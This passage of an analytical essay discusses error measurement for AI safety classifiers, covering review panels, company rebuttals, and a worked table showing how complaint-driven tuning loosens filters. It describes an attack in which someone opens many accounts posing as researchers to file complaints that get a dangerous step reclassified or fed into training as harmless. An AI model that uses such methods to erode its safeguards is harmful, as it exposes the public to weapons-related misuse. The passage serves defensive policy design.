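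Better records won't settle some disagreements, because customers and the company define an error differently. A joint panel of two experts chosen by customers, two chosen by the company and a neutral chair could help. It might review 100 disputed requests a quarter, deciding whether the classifier's decision on each followed the written policy and whether an answer would have increased the risk of serious harm. If the panel often found that blocks followed the policy but prevented no harm, the policy would need changing more than the classifier. The panel would be slow, and more people would have to read sensitive requests. Customers would also tend to submit only blocks they consider wrongful, so the company should add harmful requests that it suspects its classifiers missed.

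A company that disputes a customer's figures should be able to reply before publication. It might notice that the customer had counted the model's own refusals as blocks, or had combined results from two versions of a classifier. But a company can also use the chance to reply to delay bad news. Setting a fixed period for replies, perhaps 30 days, and printing the response beside the findings would give the company time to correct mistakes but no power to stop publication.

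A company could also contest the data in public, and sometimes it would be right to, because a sample of angry volunteers exaggerates error rates. But if the company responds with a lower rate for all users, under its own definition of an error, readers can't tell who is right. In a useful rebuttal, the company would cover the same accounts and dates, and say which verdicts it would change and how much the error rate would move.

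### Why following complaints loosens a filter

Users complain about wrongful blocks but seldom report misses. A company that tries to reduce the number of reports will therefore tend to loosen its filters, even when this does more harm than good.

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a threshold. In a month it processes 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. One in 100 wrongful blocks leads to a complaint, and one in 100 misses leads to a report.

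| Threshold | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Complaints about blocks | Expected reports of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 10 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 20 | 15 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 500 | 40 | 5 | 0.4 |

Misses rise eightfold as the threshold increases, yet each increase looks like an improvement because complaints fall from 100 to 5 and, in most months, nobody reports a miss at any setting. The example assumes that people report misses as readily as wrongful blocks, so the imbalance in reports comes only from how rare harmful requests are. Attackers' silence about misses would make it worse.

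The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. If one miss does as much harm as 500 wrongful blocks, total harm is lowest at a threshold of 60. If it does as much harm as 100, the best threshold is 70. The threshold of 80, which produces the fewest complaints, is the best of the four only if a miss is less than 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, which is hard to believe when the request is about weapons.

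Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 cuts wrongful blocks by 85%, the same as Anthropic's figure for biology, but quadruples misses. There is no evidence that this happened in August. Anthropic retrained its classifier instead of merely moving a threshold, and a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The company drew on experts as well as complaints. But customers would see an 85% drop in fallbacks in either case, so they would need the missing false-negative rate to tell whether misses rose.

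Companies also face pressure to tighten their filters. One report from Amazon's researchers led Anthropic to tighten Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within weeks, which led to more wrongful blocks. A dramatic miss can outweigh thousands of complaints about wrongful blocks, at least for a while. Filters will therefore probably loosen gradually under steady complaints and tighten suddenly after a scandal, without a measured error rate to guide either change.

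Attackers can file complaints too. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. One of them could open 20 accounts, pose as 20 graduate students, and report the same block on one step of a dangerous procedure. If the company counted complaints, this step would look like a common false positive. If it added the complaints to its training data as harmless examples, the attacker would be helping to train the classifier to allow that step. A detailed explanation of each rejected appeal would show the attacker how to word the next request.

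Identity checks make this harder, though an attacker can still steal a verified customer's login. Anthropic requires approved organizations to use multi-factor authentication and doesn't allow long-lasting API keys in workspaces with Red Team or Specialized access. For ordinary feedback, a company could use complaints only to choose which subjects to check. It would then draw its own random sample of blocks on each subject and have experts judge them, so 20 complaints about a subject would have the same effect as one.

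Before releasing a looser classifier, the company should test the old and new versions on the same harmful requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the classifier in the example would miss about 50 with a threshold of 50 and about 200 with a threshold of 70, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Out of only 20, it would miss about one and four, a difference that chance could easily explain. The company could publish both totals next to its figure for wrongful blocks without revealing the requests.
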